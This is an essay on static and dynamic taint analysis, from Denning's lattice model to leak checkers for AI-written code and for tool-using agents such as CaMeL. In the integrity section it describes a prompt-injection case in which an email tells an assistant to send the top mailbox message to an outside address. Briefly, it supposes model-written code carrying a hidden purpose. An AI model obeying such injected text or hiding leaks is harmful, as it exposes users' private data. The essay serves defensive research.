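# Static taint analysis as a bound on what AI-written code and AI agents can leak

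## What does a taint checker prove?

Static taint analysis checks, before a program runs, whether data from a protected origin can reach a place where it could escape or do harm. A taint checker reads the program's code, marks the values that come from chosen inputs, follows the marks through assignments and function calls, and reports each path by which a marked value reaches a forbidden output. Dynamic taint analysis tracks values the same way while the program runs. Programmers have long used both methods. The languages Perl and Ruby have shipped with taint tracking, and the tools TaintDroid (dynamic) and FlowDroid (static) look for phone apps that send private data, such as the user's location, to third parties.

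The method goes back to 1970s research on military and shared computers, and it fills a gap left by passwords and file permissions. Smith (2007), in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, illustrates the gap with a tax program. The program must read the user's finances to fill in the return, and it has a legitimate reason to contact its vendor for billing. Permissions can control whether the program reads the data and whether it uses the network, but not whether the billing message contains an income figure. Checking that requires tracing what happens to the data between the reading and the sending.

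With language models, this old problem now arises in two new settings. The models write code that other people run, and they are also part of programs called agents, where their output determines at run time what happens to the mail, files and records they read. What a taint checker can prove in either setting depends on what it proves about ordinary programs, which has to be stated carefully.

### A payroll script

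Suppose a company's script reads one employee's record and then writes to a log that all staff can read and to a web address that belongs to an outside benefits firm.

```
1  name, salary = read_record(employee_id)
2  log("processed " + name)
3  entry = name + ": " + salary
4  log(entry)
5  band = "standard"
6  if salary > 100000:
7      band = "senior"
8  post(benefits_site, band)
```

Line 1 contains a source, a point where protected data enters the program. The calls to `log` and `post` are sinks, points where data can escape. A label is a mark on a value that records how secret the value is, how far to trust it, or both. In this script, each label is a set of categories. `name` has the label {name}, `salary` has {salary}, and a constant such as "processed" has the empty set {}. Each sink has a ceiling, the set of categories it may receive. The log may receive names but not salaries, so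 its ceiling is {name}. The benefits firm should learn neither, so the ceiling for `post` is {}.

The rules for such labels come from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). The model has a set of security classes (the labels), a relation that defines when data in one class may flow into another, and an operator that combines classes. A value computed from two others gets the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. When labels are sets of categories, the join is their union, and data may flow to any destination whose label includes all of the data's categories.

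Denning argued that the labels have to form a lattice, an ordering in which any two elements have a unique least upper bound and a unique greatest lower bound. Most of the argument is about consistency. If a policy allows a value to move from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, it should also allow the value to move directly from *a* to *c*, since a program can already move it there in two permitted steps. The lattice also lets a checker verify each statement separately, because a sequence of statements that all pass is secure as a whole. Denning also gave an example close to the payroll script, a database with names in one class and salaries in another, where the lattice makes it possible to set a separate rule for data that pairs a name with a salary.

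Line 2 joins {} with {name} to give {name}, which the log's ceiling allows. Line 3 joins {name} with {salary}, so `entry` carries {name, salary}. Line 4 sends `entry` to the log, whose ceiling lacks the salary category, so the checker reports a violation. This is an explicit flow, in which the program copies data or computes new data from it, and each step appears in an assignment or a call.

Lines 5 to 8 never copy the salary, and `band` can only hold one of two words that the programmer typed in. Even so, the benefits firm learns from the word whether the employee earns more than 100,000. This is an implicit flow, in which information passes through whether a branch runs, even when it does not run. If an employee earns 90,000, the program skips line 7 and the firm receives "standard", so it knows that the pay is at most 100,000. Denning made the same point with a one-line conditional and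 saw implicit flows as the main difficulty in checking information flow, because a checker has to account for operations that a given run never executes.

A checker can catch implicit flows by keeping a label for the point of execution. Denning credits this idea to Fenton, who attached a security class to the program counter, the register that holds the machine's position in the program. The program-counter label starts at {}. When the checker enters the branch at line 6, it joins this label with the condition's label, which gives {salary}, and it restores the old label when it leaves the branch. Each variable assigned inside the branch gets the program-counter label along with the labels of its data, so line 7 gives `band` the label {salary}, although "senior" is a public word. Two paths lead to line 8, one with `band` at {} and one with `band` at {salary}. The checker joins the two labels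 to get {salary}, which exceeds the ceiling of {} on `post`, so `post` fails the check.

*Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) builds the check into a compiler without carrying a program-counter label from line to line. The programmer declares one fixed label for each variable. For each conditional, the compiler computes the greatest lower bound of the labels of the variables assigned in the body, and verifies that the condition's label may flow to that bound. The payroll script still fails under any honest declaration. If the programmer declares `band` as {}, the conditional fails, because {salary} may not flow into {}. If the programmer declares it as {salary}, the conditional passes but line 8 fails.

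### Soundness and the two kinds of error

A taint checker is sound if it misses no forbidden flow in any program that meets its stated assumptions. Approval from a sound checker therefore proves that such a program has no forbidden flow. A checker can err by over-approximating, which causes false alarms about flows that cannot happen, or by under-approximating, which misses flows that can happen and leaves leaks undetected.

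Rice's theorem, from 1951, rules out a checker with neither false alarms nor missed leaks. The theorem covers every property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can always finish and always correctly decide whether a program has such a property, and "never leaks a salary" is one of them. Denning and Denning gave a direct argument for leaks, which carries over easily to the payroll script. Suppose a program calls a function `f`, which has no access to sinks, and then executes `log(salary)`. The salary reaches the log exactly when `f` finishes. A checker that judged every such program correctly would also decide, for every `f`, whether it halts, and no algorithm can do that.

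So a checker that always answers must err in at least one direction, and many working tools err in both. Denning and Denning chose over-approximation. Whether some execution causes a forbidden flow is undecidable, so their compiler checks whether the program's text specifies such a flow. They acknowledged that it therefore rejects some secure programs. One of their examples tests whether *x* equals 0, then tests inside that branch whether *x* differs from 0 before making a forbidden assignment. No execution can reach that assignment, but the compiler still rejects the program. It would likewise reject a payroll program with a line that posts the salary whenever the month is greater than 12. A more precise analysis could accept both programs, but by Rice's theorem there will always be other secure programs that it rejects.

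Denning and Denning also proved that their compiler certifies a program only if it is secure. Yet nineteen years later, *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) stated that nobody had satisfactorily established the soundness of Denning's analysis. The likely reason is that the 1977 proof, which works by induction over the program's syntax, shows only that the policy permits every flow the program's text specifies. It leaves the notion of a flow informal and does not connect the labels to anything an observer could learn by watching the program run. Volpano and colleagues recast the analysis as a type system, a set of rules that a compiler applies to each phrase of the program, and proved that every program that passes has a property stated purely in terms of its runs.

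### Noninterference, and what checkers settle for

That property is a form of noninterference, a term that goes back to Goguen and Meseguer in 1982. To keep the definition short, treat the salary as the only secret and everything else as public, and suppose that the observer reads both the log and the messages to the benefits firm. Let *m₁* and *m₂* be two starting states of a program *P* that agree on all public inputs. Let Out(*P*, *m*) be the sequence of public outputs when *P* runs from state *m*, with a closing mark if the run finishes. A deterministic program *P* satisfies noninterference if, for every such pair,

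Out(*P*, *m₁*) = Out(*P*, *m₂*).

The property holds if changing the secret changes nothing that the observer can see. Running the payroll script twice for the same employee, with salaries of 90,000 and 120,000, tests this. Line 4 logs a different figure each time and line 8 posts a different word, so each line violates the property on its own.

Few practical checkers enforce quite this much. Suppose a script loops forever if the salary exceeds 100,000 and otherwise logs "done". An observer who sees "done" learns that the salary is at most 100,000. Denning's rules let the script pass because the loop body assigns nothing and the logging comes after the loop. To forbid it, a checker would have to prove that loops terminate, which is hard, or ban every loop whose condition involves a secret. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues,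 2008) calls the ban draconian.

Most of the field instead accepts termination-insensitive noninterference, which ignores what an observer learns from whether the program finishes. For every pair of states that agree on public inputs, Out(*P*, *m₁*) and Out(*P*, *m₂*) must be equal, or one must be a prefix of the other, ending where its run got stuck. Smith gives a simpler version for programs that deliver their results only at the end. If two starting memories agree on the public variables and both runs finish, the final memories must also agree on those variables. Askarov and colleagues also state the condition in terms of what an observer knows. The observer may learn from each new output that it occurred, but nothing more from its value. They proved that a Denning-style type system with an explicit program-counter label guarantees the condition for programs that produce output as they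 run. According to their paper, such programs can leak more than the single bit that earlier authors had assumed, though how much more must be calculated separately.

Everyday taint trackers follow explicit flows and ignore implicit ones. For a long time nobody had a general account of what such a tool proves, and Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues (2016) set out to supply one in *Explicit Secrecy*. For each run of a program, their definition keeps only the assignments and outputs performed, in order, and leaves out every test. The result is a straight-line program, which can be treated as a function *f* from starting states to outputs. The original program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every run, the corresponding *f* gives the same outputs on any two starting states that agree on public inputs.

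With a salary of 120,000, lines 5 to 8 of the payroll script reduce to three steps: set `band` to "standard", set `band` to "senior", and post `band`. Those steps post "senior" whatever the salary is, so lines 5 to 8 satisfy explicit secrecy. Line 4 violates it because it reduces to a step that logs the salary.

Explicit secrecy is weaker than noninterference for the leaks people usually worry about, but in general neither property implies the other. Schoepe and colleagues give a program that, in payroll terms, logs the salary if the salary is 0 and logs a literal 0 otherwise. The observer always sees 0 and learns nothing, so noninterference permits the program. Explicit secrecy forbids it because, once the condition is ignored, the run with a salary of 0 is just the step "log the salary".

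| What the script does | Noninterference | Termination-insensitive noninterference | Explicit secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs name and salary (lines 3–4) | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Posts a pay band chosen by a test on salary (lines 5–8) | forbids | forbids | permits |
| Loops forever if salary is over 100,000, else logs "done" | forbids | permits | permits |
| Logs salary if it is 0, else logs 0 | permits | permits | forbids |
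| Logs salary minus salary | permits | permits | permits |

All three properties permit the last row, but a checker that only joins labels rejects it because `salary` appears in the expression. This rejection is an over-approximation, whichever property the checker is meant to enforce.

The table also shows why the word "sound" is uninformative by itself. Schoepe and colleagues proved that simplified cores of several kinds of taint tracker are sound for explicit secrecy: the run-time tracking in Perl and Ruby, the engine beneath two tools for analysing machine code, and a static analysis like FlowDroid's. The same trackers are unsound for noninterference, and they miss the leak of the pay band. A buyer who hears only that a tool is "sound" can't tell whether it will catch line 8.

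Ignoring implicit flows is a deliberate trade-off. Control flow is hard to track in large languages, especially those like JavaScript, where it is difficult to predict the side effects of the path that a run did not take. In *We are Family*, Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld describe a field split between heavyweight methods, which offer formal guarantees but are little used in practice, and lightweight tainting, which finds bugs but guarantees little. Whether the trade-off is a good one depends on who wrote the program, because a careless programmer is much more likely to log a whole record than to encode a salary in a series of branches, while a hostile one can deliberately use the flows that the tool ignores.

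These definitions also leave out running time. Smith reproduces a small program that does the same amount of work whether or not a secret is zero, but that took twice as long on a local server when the secret was zero because of how the data fitted into the processor's cache. Denning and Denning had already excluded running time, power consumption and noise from what their compiler could certify. The property being proved includes an assumption about what the observer can see, and the proof covers only that observer.

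### Integrity and prompt injection

The method for checking secrecy, which concerns what leaks out, also works almost unchanged for integrity, which concerns what untrusted data can influence. Smith orders two labels, untainted below tainted, so the same rules that kept secrets out of public variables now keep tainted data out of untainted ones. The textbook example is text from a web form that ends up inside a database command. In the payroll script, if `benefits_site` came from a notes field that employees can edit, an employee could choose where the message goes. That would violate integrity even if the message contained nothing secret.

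A checker can track secrecy and trust at once. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each value a pair of labels, so that trusted public data sits at the bottom of the lattice and untrusted secret data at the top. They also show a version that uses sets of people, where combined data keeps only the readers its sources share but all of their writers. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, then only Ben and Cal may read a text that combines them. If those same groups can write the documents, any of the four may have influenced the combined text.

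In ordinary software, a team can often treat integrity and secrecy as separate problems. Prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions contained in the data it reads, makes that difficult. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an AI assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager, but one of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Conventional code would treat that instruction as text to copy. A language model receives the user's request and the email in a single stream of text, and it may act on either. If it acts on the email, a stranger's text has selected the action, and this integrity failure becomes a secrecy failure when the assistant sends the message.

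A rule at the sink can address either half. Under a secrecy rule, a message may go only to people who are entitled to read everything that went into it. Costa and colleagues point out that an injection can still steer the assistant under this rule, but it cannot cause a forbidden disclosure. Under an integrity rule, the assistant may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice of action or its arguments. This blocks the hijacking, but used alone it would still let secrets out on trusted instructions. Costa and colleagues treat those disclosures as intended. When both rules apply, a call that sends data out needs a trusted origin and a recipient who is entitled to read the data.

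### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a task and a description of some tools, which are functions such as `read_emails` or `send_message`. It replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run one of the functions with arguments the model supplies. The program executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer. In taint checking terms, a tool that reads a mailbox is a source and a tool that sends a message is a sink. The model reads what the source returns and writes the arguments passed to the sink.

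One common design, which Willison proposed as the Dual LLM pattern, divides that middle position between two models. A planner model decides which tools the agent calls. A quarantined model reads the untrusted or secret data, has no tools, and only returns a value. For the email task, the planner model requests the emails and gets back only a variable name for them. It then has the quarantined model summarise the emails, and passes the summary's variable name to `send_message`. A hidden instruction in one of the emails can still spoil the summary, but it cannot choose the next tool or the recipient as long as the planner model never receives the contents of the variables.

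Costa and colleagues built a system along these lines, in which the surrounding program tracks labels as the agent runs. They state that this tracking guarantees explicit secrecy. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data that steered those choices. They argue that noninterference would be too restrictive, since it would come close to banning every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent has used any tool that reads a secret. An email assistant would be of little use if it could not send anything after opening the mailbox.

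Researchers often compare defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in banking, workspace, Slack and travel settings, run with and without prompt injections. A benchmark score measures how often a particular set of attacks failed, while a soundness proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but only for the property proved and only while its assumptions hold.

Taint checkers can be used on AI output in two settings. In the first, a model writes code that joins a codebase. The checker runs before the change goes in, and a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time. The code may then stay in service for years, and the likely source of trouble is a mistake, or possibly a hidden purpose, in what the model wrote. In the second, an agent writes code or composes tool calls, and the machine executes them at once with no reviewer in between. A false alarm halts the task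 or triggers a request for the user's approval, and Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue among people who get many such requests. The likely source of trouble in this setting is outside text, such as a stray email whose author may have influenced the program.

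## What do working taint checkers miss?

The soundness proofs by Volpano and colleagues and by Schoepe and colleagues cover small model languages with little more than assignments, branches and loops. Programs in Java, JavaScript, Python or Go also look up functions by name at run time, download code and call large libraries. To follow data through such a program, a taint checker first builds a call graph, which records which functions can call which others. If a call is missing from the graph, the checker may never analyse the called function, and would then miss any leak in it.

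Most tool builders know about these gaps and leave them open on purpose. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that didn't make deliberately unsound choices. They describe a typical tool as having a sound core that over-approximates the common features of a language, for instance by considering both branches of every conditional. The tool under-approximates a few difficult features, ignoring some of their possible behaviours. They call such a tool "soundy".

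### Why designers leave the gaps

A checker can usually treat the difficult features soundly, but doing so makes it useless. When a Java program asks for a class whose name is in a variable, for example, the checker could assume that the program may get any class. Smaragdakis, one of the manifesto's authors, rejects this option in lecture slides as too imprecise. The imprecision also slows the analysis, which has to track enormous sets of possibilities from line to line.

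Designers also accept losing some real calls to reduce false alarms. Utture, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, trained a filter that deletes doubtful calls from a call graph, at the risk of deleting some real ones. In a null-pointer checker, the filter cut the false-positive rate from 73% to 23%. Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, say that designers also trade soundness for more automation and fewer annotations for programmers to write.

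Livshits and colleagues argue that most users, including users of security tools, can accept a checker that misses some bugs. That seems right for a bug finder, since a missed bug leaves the user no worse off than having no tool. The argument is much less convincing when the checker's approval is the only safeguard before a program can access a mailbox.

They also demanded that papers disclose their unsound choices. Papers tend to mention these in passing, and a reader learns little from a phrase like "sound except for `eval`" if nearly every large JavaScript program calls `eval`. Six years later, *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques* (2021) reported that research papers and documentation still left many unsound assumptions unstated, and suggested that developers may have unknowingly inherited some of them from earlier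 research.

### How a flow disappears

Reflection lets a program look up a class or function by a name held in a string. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives an example in which a Java program puts the class name "Target" in a variable, creates an object of that class through the variable, and calls the object's `hello` method. The analysis framework OPAL can resolve the lookup only if the name appears directly in the lookup call. Here the name is in a variable, so the call to `hello` is missing from the call graph, even though the program set the variable just one line earlier. If `hello` logged a salary, a taint checker built on that graph would report nothing. A more precise analysis could handle this example, but *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (2017) points out that the strings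 are often unknown before the program runs.

The function `eval` runs a string as program code. The line `eval("lo" + "g(salary)")` logs the salary, although the program's text contains no call to `log`. A checker could join those two strings, but it can't work out in advance a string that arrives from a server. *SEA* (2017), a paper on analysing strings that programs execute, explains that the control-flow graph the checker needs to start from changes as the program runs. According to Livshits and colleagues, a practical tool may treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can determine the exact string beforehand.

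Dynamic loading brings in whole files of code while a program runs. Suppose the payroll script downloads a plug-in from the benefits firm and hands it the employee's record. If the plug-in then posts the salary somewhere, the sink is in a file that was not on the machine when the checker ran.

Java programs can call native code, which is machine code usually compiled from C. The file exists, but a checker for Java typically can't read it and stops at the call. If a program passes a salary to a compression routine written in C, the result may come back without the salary's label. The routine could also open its own network connection.

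Aliasing means that two variables refer to the same object:

```
a = new_message()
b = a
b.text = salary
log(a.text)
```

The script stores the salary through `b` and reads it through `a`. To catch the leak, a checker needs a pointer analysis to estimate which variables may refer to the same object. Such an analysis can lose track of objects inside containers. Rafieian and colleagues traced one missing call in WALA, another Java framework, to a program that put an object into a map and later took it out again. WALA had no model of maps in that configuration, so it lost track of the object, and it would also lose track of a salary stored and retrieved this way. In C, a program can also use pointer arithmetic to compute the address of almost any object, and many tools ignore the effects of this arithmetic.

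Taint checkers can miss leaks in concurrent code because they miss a call or the order of events. On Android, a program starts a background task by calling `execute`, and the system later runs the task's `doInBackground` method, which no line of the program calls. Samhi (2024) uses this as a basic example of a break in the chain of calls that a tool has to model specially. For the order of events, suppose one thread writes a salary into a shared buffer and then erases it, while another thread logs the buffer. A checker that goes through the first thread in order will treat the buffer as empty and miss that the second thread can log the salary before it is erased.

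The most common gap is in library code. Even a "hello world" program in Java can depend on 3,000 classes (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026, *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*). Tools therefore rely on flow summaries, short descriptions of which inputs of a library function can reach which of its outputs. If a function has no summary and the tool can't analyse its code, the tool has to treat it as passing through either nothing, which hides leaks, or everything, which causes false alarms. Handwritten summaries can also be wrong. For example, if the summary of a text-formatting function omits its second argument, a salary passed as that argument loses its label.

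### How much goes missing

Researchers measure a static call graph's recall by running the program, recording what executes, and calculating the share of that activity that also appears in the graph. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (Sui, Dietrich and colleagues, 2020) measured recall for 31 Java programs, using the programs' own tests and generated ones. The median recall, counted in methods (Java's functions), was 88.4%. Turning on support for reflection and similar features raised it to 93.5% but greatly increased running time. The main causes of missed methods were objects that native code creates or fetches, and methods that the Java runtime calls by itself. Reflective method calls were a smaller cause.

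Counting only methods makes a taint checker's call graph look more complete than it is. The graph may include a method because of one harmless call but miss the call that passes it a salary. In *Total Recall?*, Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024) counted both methods and calls for eight analyses from four frameworks. They also objected to using test suite runs as the baseline, because tests enter a program at points where the static analysis doesn't start, which can distort the result in either direction. Instead, they ran four Java programs, each from one fixed entry point, on inputs from public collections, inputs they wrote by hand, and inputs from a fuzzer, a tool that mutates existing inputs to reach new code.

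On Batik, a graphics toolkit, the framework Doop found 65.4% of the methods that ran but only 30.0% of the calls. For OPAL, higher recall came with lower precision. Its crudest analysis, which looks only at the class hierarchy, found 93.1% of the calls that ran, but fewer than 1% of the 5 million calls in its graph occurred in the recorded runs. OPAL's more precise analysis, which tracks pointers, produced 129,000 calls, of which 21.6% occurred, but it found only 58.2% of the calls that ran. The true precision of both is probably higher, because no set of test runs covers everything a program can do.

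Xerces, a library for reading XML files, is the extreme case. Java's standard library chooses the Xerces parser by reading a class name from a system setting. None of the three pointer-tracking analyses could follow this reflective step, so each returned an empty graph for the core of Xerces. A taint checker relying on such a graph would have reported no leaks in the core because it had analysed none of that code.

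The gaps seen with Java servers and libraries also occur with Android apps and Python programs. In *Call graph soundness in Android static analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) ran 13 static tools on 1,000 Android apps and found that the tools missed an average of 61% of the methods that executed. The runs covered an average of only 8% of each app's code, so the tools missed much of what executes even in shallow use. For Python, Helm and colleagues cite PyCG, which passes 92% of a suite of small tests but has a recall of about 70% on five real applications.

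Users still can't tell from a percentage whether a tool misses calls in their own program. Rafieian and colleagues used a language-model agent to find out why OPAL, WALA and a third framework, Soot, had missed 1,459 calls that occurred at run time. For each cause, the agent had to supply a test program that reproduced the missed call, code that detected the pattern during a run, and a warning inside the analysis tool at the point where it failed. The agent explained 151 missed calls directly, and a manual audit confirmed every explanation. The researchers automatically matched another 1,227 to those causes, and the match was correct for 86 of a sample of 100 that they re-analysed. The warnings then flagged 74% to 92% of the missed calls in programs that the agent had not studied. Such warnings come close to the disclosure called for in the soundiness manifesto. Some of the causes were bugs,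 and Soot's maintainers fixed three. WALA's maintainers described another cause, the handling of exceptions that the Java runtime raises by itself, as a deliberate trade-off.

A taint checker can lose track of data even when its call graph is complete, because the call graph is only one component. Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim (2018), in *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?*, tested six whole taint checkers on small apps with known leaks and on 30 real apps. They scored each tool by F-measure, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 (no real leaks found) to 1.

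| Feature tested | Mean of six tools | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | 0.50 | 1.00 (FlowDroid) |
| Aliasing | 0.31 | 0.67 (FlowDroid, IccTA) |
| Reflection | 0.13 | 0.33 (DroidSafe) |
| Dynamic loading | 0.08 | 0.50 (Amandroid) |
| Native code | 0.06 | 0.33 (Amandroid) |
| Implicit flows | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The means somewhat understate how well the tools can perform. DIALDroid looks only for leaks between app components, so it scores 0 in every row. The aliasing row is based on four apps, only one of which leaks. All the tools ran with their default settings, and FlowDroid's option for implicit flows is off by default.

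The tools' developers never claimed to support the cases in the last four rows, so the low scores there don't contradict anything they said. All but five of their claims about supported features proved correct. Their accuracy claims were less reliable. Pauck and colleagues could reproduce only one published accuracy figure, FlowDroid's, on a small subset of the tests. DIALDroid's paper reported an F-measure of 0.91 for leaks between apps, but the tool reached 0.625.

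On the real apps, FlowDroid found all 22 confirmed leaks, while Amandroid found one. But the researchers built the list of confirmed leaks by inspecting flows that at least two of the six tools had reported. The list excludes any leak that every tool missed, so FlowDroid's perfect score is weak evidence of what it misses.

### Guessing a summary and proving it

For libraries, at least, there may be a way to close the gap without making the analysis unbearably slow. Kishor and colleagues at Amazon use a language model to propose a flow summary for each difficult function in a Go program, then use a conventional algorithm to try to prove the summary sound. A summary is sound if it includes every explicit flow that the function, or anything it calls, can cause. The proof should fail if the summary is unsound, so the model is outside the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for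 the guarantee to hold.

Their running example is a function that parses a web request and logs it. In simplified form:

```
ProcessReq(log, req):
    body = parseReq(req)
    if body is empty:
        return error("failed to parse req")
    logReq(log, body, req)    # logs req.Host + body in a new thread
    return nil
```

The model predicts that data flows only from `req` to `log`. The algorithm compares this prediction with the most general summary, in which every input reaches every output. Besides the return value, `log` and `req` count as outputs because both are pointers and the function could write to the memory they point to. The most general summary has four flows, and removing the predicted one leaves three "must-not-flows": from `req` to the return value, from `log` to the return value, and from `log` to `req`. If the algorithm can prove that none of these occurs, the prediction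 is sound.

It tries cheap arguments first:

1. A types analysis discards flows into parameters that Go passes by copying, since changes to a copy never reach the caller. This doesn't help here, because `req` is a pointer.
2. An immutability analysis discards flows into memory that the function never modifies, and into return values that are always constants. `ProcessReq` returns either `nil` or a fixed error message, so both flows to the return value go. The flow from `log` to `req` stays, because the pointer analysis wrongly concludes that `parseReq` might modify the request.
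3. A read analysis discards flows out of inputs that the function never reads. `logReq` uses the logger, so this doesn't help either.

To check the remaining flow, the algorithm traces data through the body of `ProcessReq` alone and treats the functions it calls as unknown. A constraint solver then finds the most permissive summaries those functions could have without letting data from `log` reach `req`. For `parseReq`, this is the most general summary, which is true of any function with those inputs and outputs, so the algorithm never has to analyse the complicated parser. For `logReq`, the summary allows everything except flows into `req` and the flow from `req` to `body`. The algorithm checks this summary in the same way. `body` is a string, which Go passes by copying, and nothing in `logReq` modifies the request, so no must-not-flows are left and the original guess is proved.

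The team tested the method on six Go codebases with 16 properties to prove, such as that user input never reaches a log. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 97 summaries. Some described interfaces with many implementations, so the algorithm had to check 2,535 methods in all. It proved the summaries sound for 93% of these methods. For another 2%, it completed the proof, but the code used a feature such as reflection that could invalidate it. The remaining 5% failed, all in one codebase, where the model gave up on an interface with many implementations.

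With the summaries, the taint checker proved nine properties on which it had previously timed out after 30 minutes. Checking the summaries and running the taint analysis took between 17 seconds and three and a half minutes for each of the three codebases. The summaries caused no new false alarms.

The 93% figure overstates how hard the task was. For more than 2,000 of the methods, the model used the most general summary, which needs no proof. In two of the smaller codebases, the algorithm fully proved only about a third of the methods, and the team had to check the rest by hand. The nine properties are better evidence that the method is useful.

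The proofs also assume that the code doesn't use reflection or unsafe memory operations and has no data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordination and at least one writes to it. The tool flags any reflection or unsafe operations it finds, but it doesn't check for data races. It also assumes that the call graph is complete, which the measurements on Java give some reason to doubt, and that the ready-made summaries of Go's standard library are correct. Because an interface's summary has to hold for every implementation in the program, the user must repeat the check whenever the program changes.

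The method does not track implicit flows. `ProcessReq` returns an error exactly when the request has an empty body, so its return value reveals whether the body is empty. The immutability analysis discards the flow to the return value because each possible value is a constant. The same reasoning would mark the pay band in the payroll script as safe.

### Languages that leave the difficult features out

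Another approach is to change the program to suit the checker. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent their reports on missed calls, and it rewrote the programs to eliminate 30 of 47 missed calls while keeping the programs working. A restricted language goes further by making most of the troublesome patterns impossible to write.

The main industrial example is SPARK, a subset of the language Ada that engineers use for aircraft, railway signalling and other critical software. Ada has no `eval` and no Java-style reflection, and SPARK adds strict rules on aliasing, pointers and data that tasks share. Programmers can attach flow contracts to each procedure. A `Global` contract lists the global variables that the procedure uses, and a `Depends` contract lists the inputs that each output depends on. The pay-band step could look like this:

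```
procedure Choose_Band (Salary : in Integer; Band : out Pay_Band)
  with Global  => null,
       Depends => (Band => Salary);
```

SPARK's verification tool, GNATprove, checks each procedure's contract against its body. Dependence includes the conditions that decide which assignment runs, so a programmer who declared that `Band` depends on nothing would get an error, even though the body assigns only constants. When one procedure calls another, the tool uses the called procedure's contract instead of retracing its body. The contracts are in effect flow summaries that cover implicit flows, and the tool checks them every time it analyses the code.

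Rust is more widely used and offers some of the same benefits. Its types record which function may modify an object and for how long. Kishor and colleagues cite Flowistry, a tool that uses this information to soundly infer explicit and implicit flows from a function's type signature alone. Scala's safe mode applies a similar idea to code that agents write.

The checkers for these languages also over-approximate. GNATprove's flow analysis treats an array as a single object, so one secret element makes everything later read from the array depend on the secret. Few whole systems are written in a restricted language alone. When a SPARK program calls a routine written in C, GNATprove assumes the routine's contract is correct, so a wrong contract can hide a leak, as a wrong library summary can in Java or Go.

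## What can a check before the run catch that a monitor during the run cannot?

Many of the gaps in working taint checkers exist because the checkers have to predict what a program will do. A monitor tracks labels while the program runs, so it has much less to predict. If a program looks up a class by name, the monitor can follow whichever class the program gets. A monitor can also handle aliasing. Birgisson, Hedin and Sabelfeld (2012), in *Boosting the Permissiveness of Dynamic Information-Flow Tracking by Testing*, point out that it keeps each label with the stored value, so it finds the same label through every variable that refers to the object. Two of the best-known defences for AI agents, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, are monitors.

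A monitor observes only one run, while noninterference compares runs. If the payroll script posts "senior", that run doesn't show whether a lower salary would have produced a different word. Clarkson and Schneider call such properties hyperproperties, because they concern sets of runs and a single run cannot show whether they hold. A static checker applies its rules to both branches of every conditional without running the program, so its approval covers all runs.

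### A leak through a line that never runs

The standard example of what a monitor can miss is due to Fenton, in 1974. In payroll terms, it looks like this:

```
1  senior = true
2  junior = true
3  if salary > 100000:
4      junior = false
5  if junior:
6      senior = false
7  post(benefits_site, senior)
```

Suppose a monitor applies the usual label rules as the script runs, updating each variable's label when the script assigns it a value. The ceiling for `post` is still {}.

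| | Salary is 120,000 | Salary is 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| After line 4 | `junior` is false, label {salary} | `junior` is true, label {} |
| After line 6 | `senior` is true, label {} | `senior` is false, label {} |
| Line 7 | posts true | posts false |

The monitor allows both posts, so the firm learns whether the employee earns more than 100,000. In the first run, the script skips line 6 because of the salary, but the monitor relabels a variable only when the script assigns it, so `senior` keeps its public label. In the second run, the script skips line 4 because of the salary, so `junior` keeps its public label.

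The leak depends on letting labels change during the run. If every variable has a fixed label, a monitor can block assignments to public variables under secret conditions. In *From dynamic to static and back*, Sabelfeld and Russo (2009) showed for a simple language that such a monitor guarantees termination-insensitive noninterference, just as Denning's static rules do. But someone then has to choose a label for every variable, which is awkward for code that a model has just written. Birgisson and colleagues note that when labels can change, a policy only has to specify sources and sinks.

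### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 as a refinement of the Dual LLM pattern. In CaMeL, the planner model writes a whole program instead of choosing one tool call at a time:

1. The planner model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the plan. It attaches to each value a record of where the value came from and who may read it, and carries these records along as the plan computes new values.
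3. When the plan needs something from a text, such as a date from an email, it calls the quarantined model, which has to return its answer in a specified format.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that checks the records on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

For the task of summarising project emails for a manager, the plan might be three lines long:

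```
emails = read_emails("Project X")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise the progress", emails)
send_message(manager, summary)
```

An instruction hidden in one of the emails can't add a fourth line. The policy on `send_message` then checks whether the manager is allowed to read what went into the summary.

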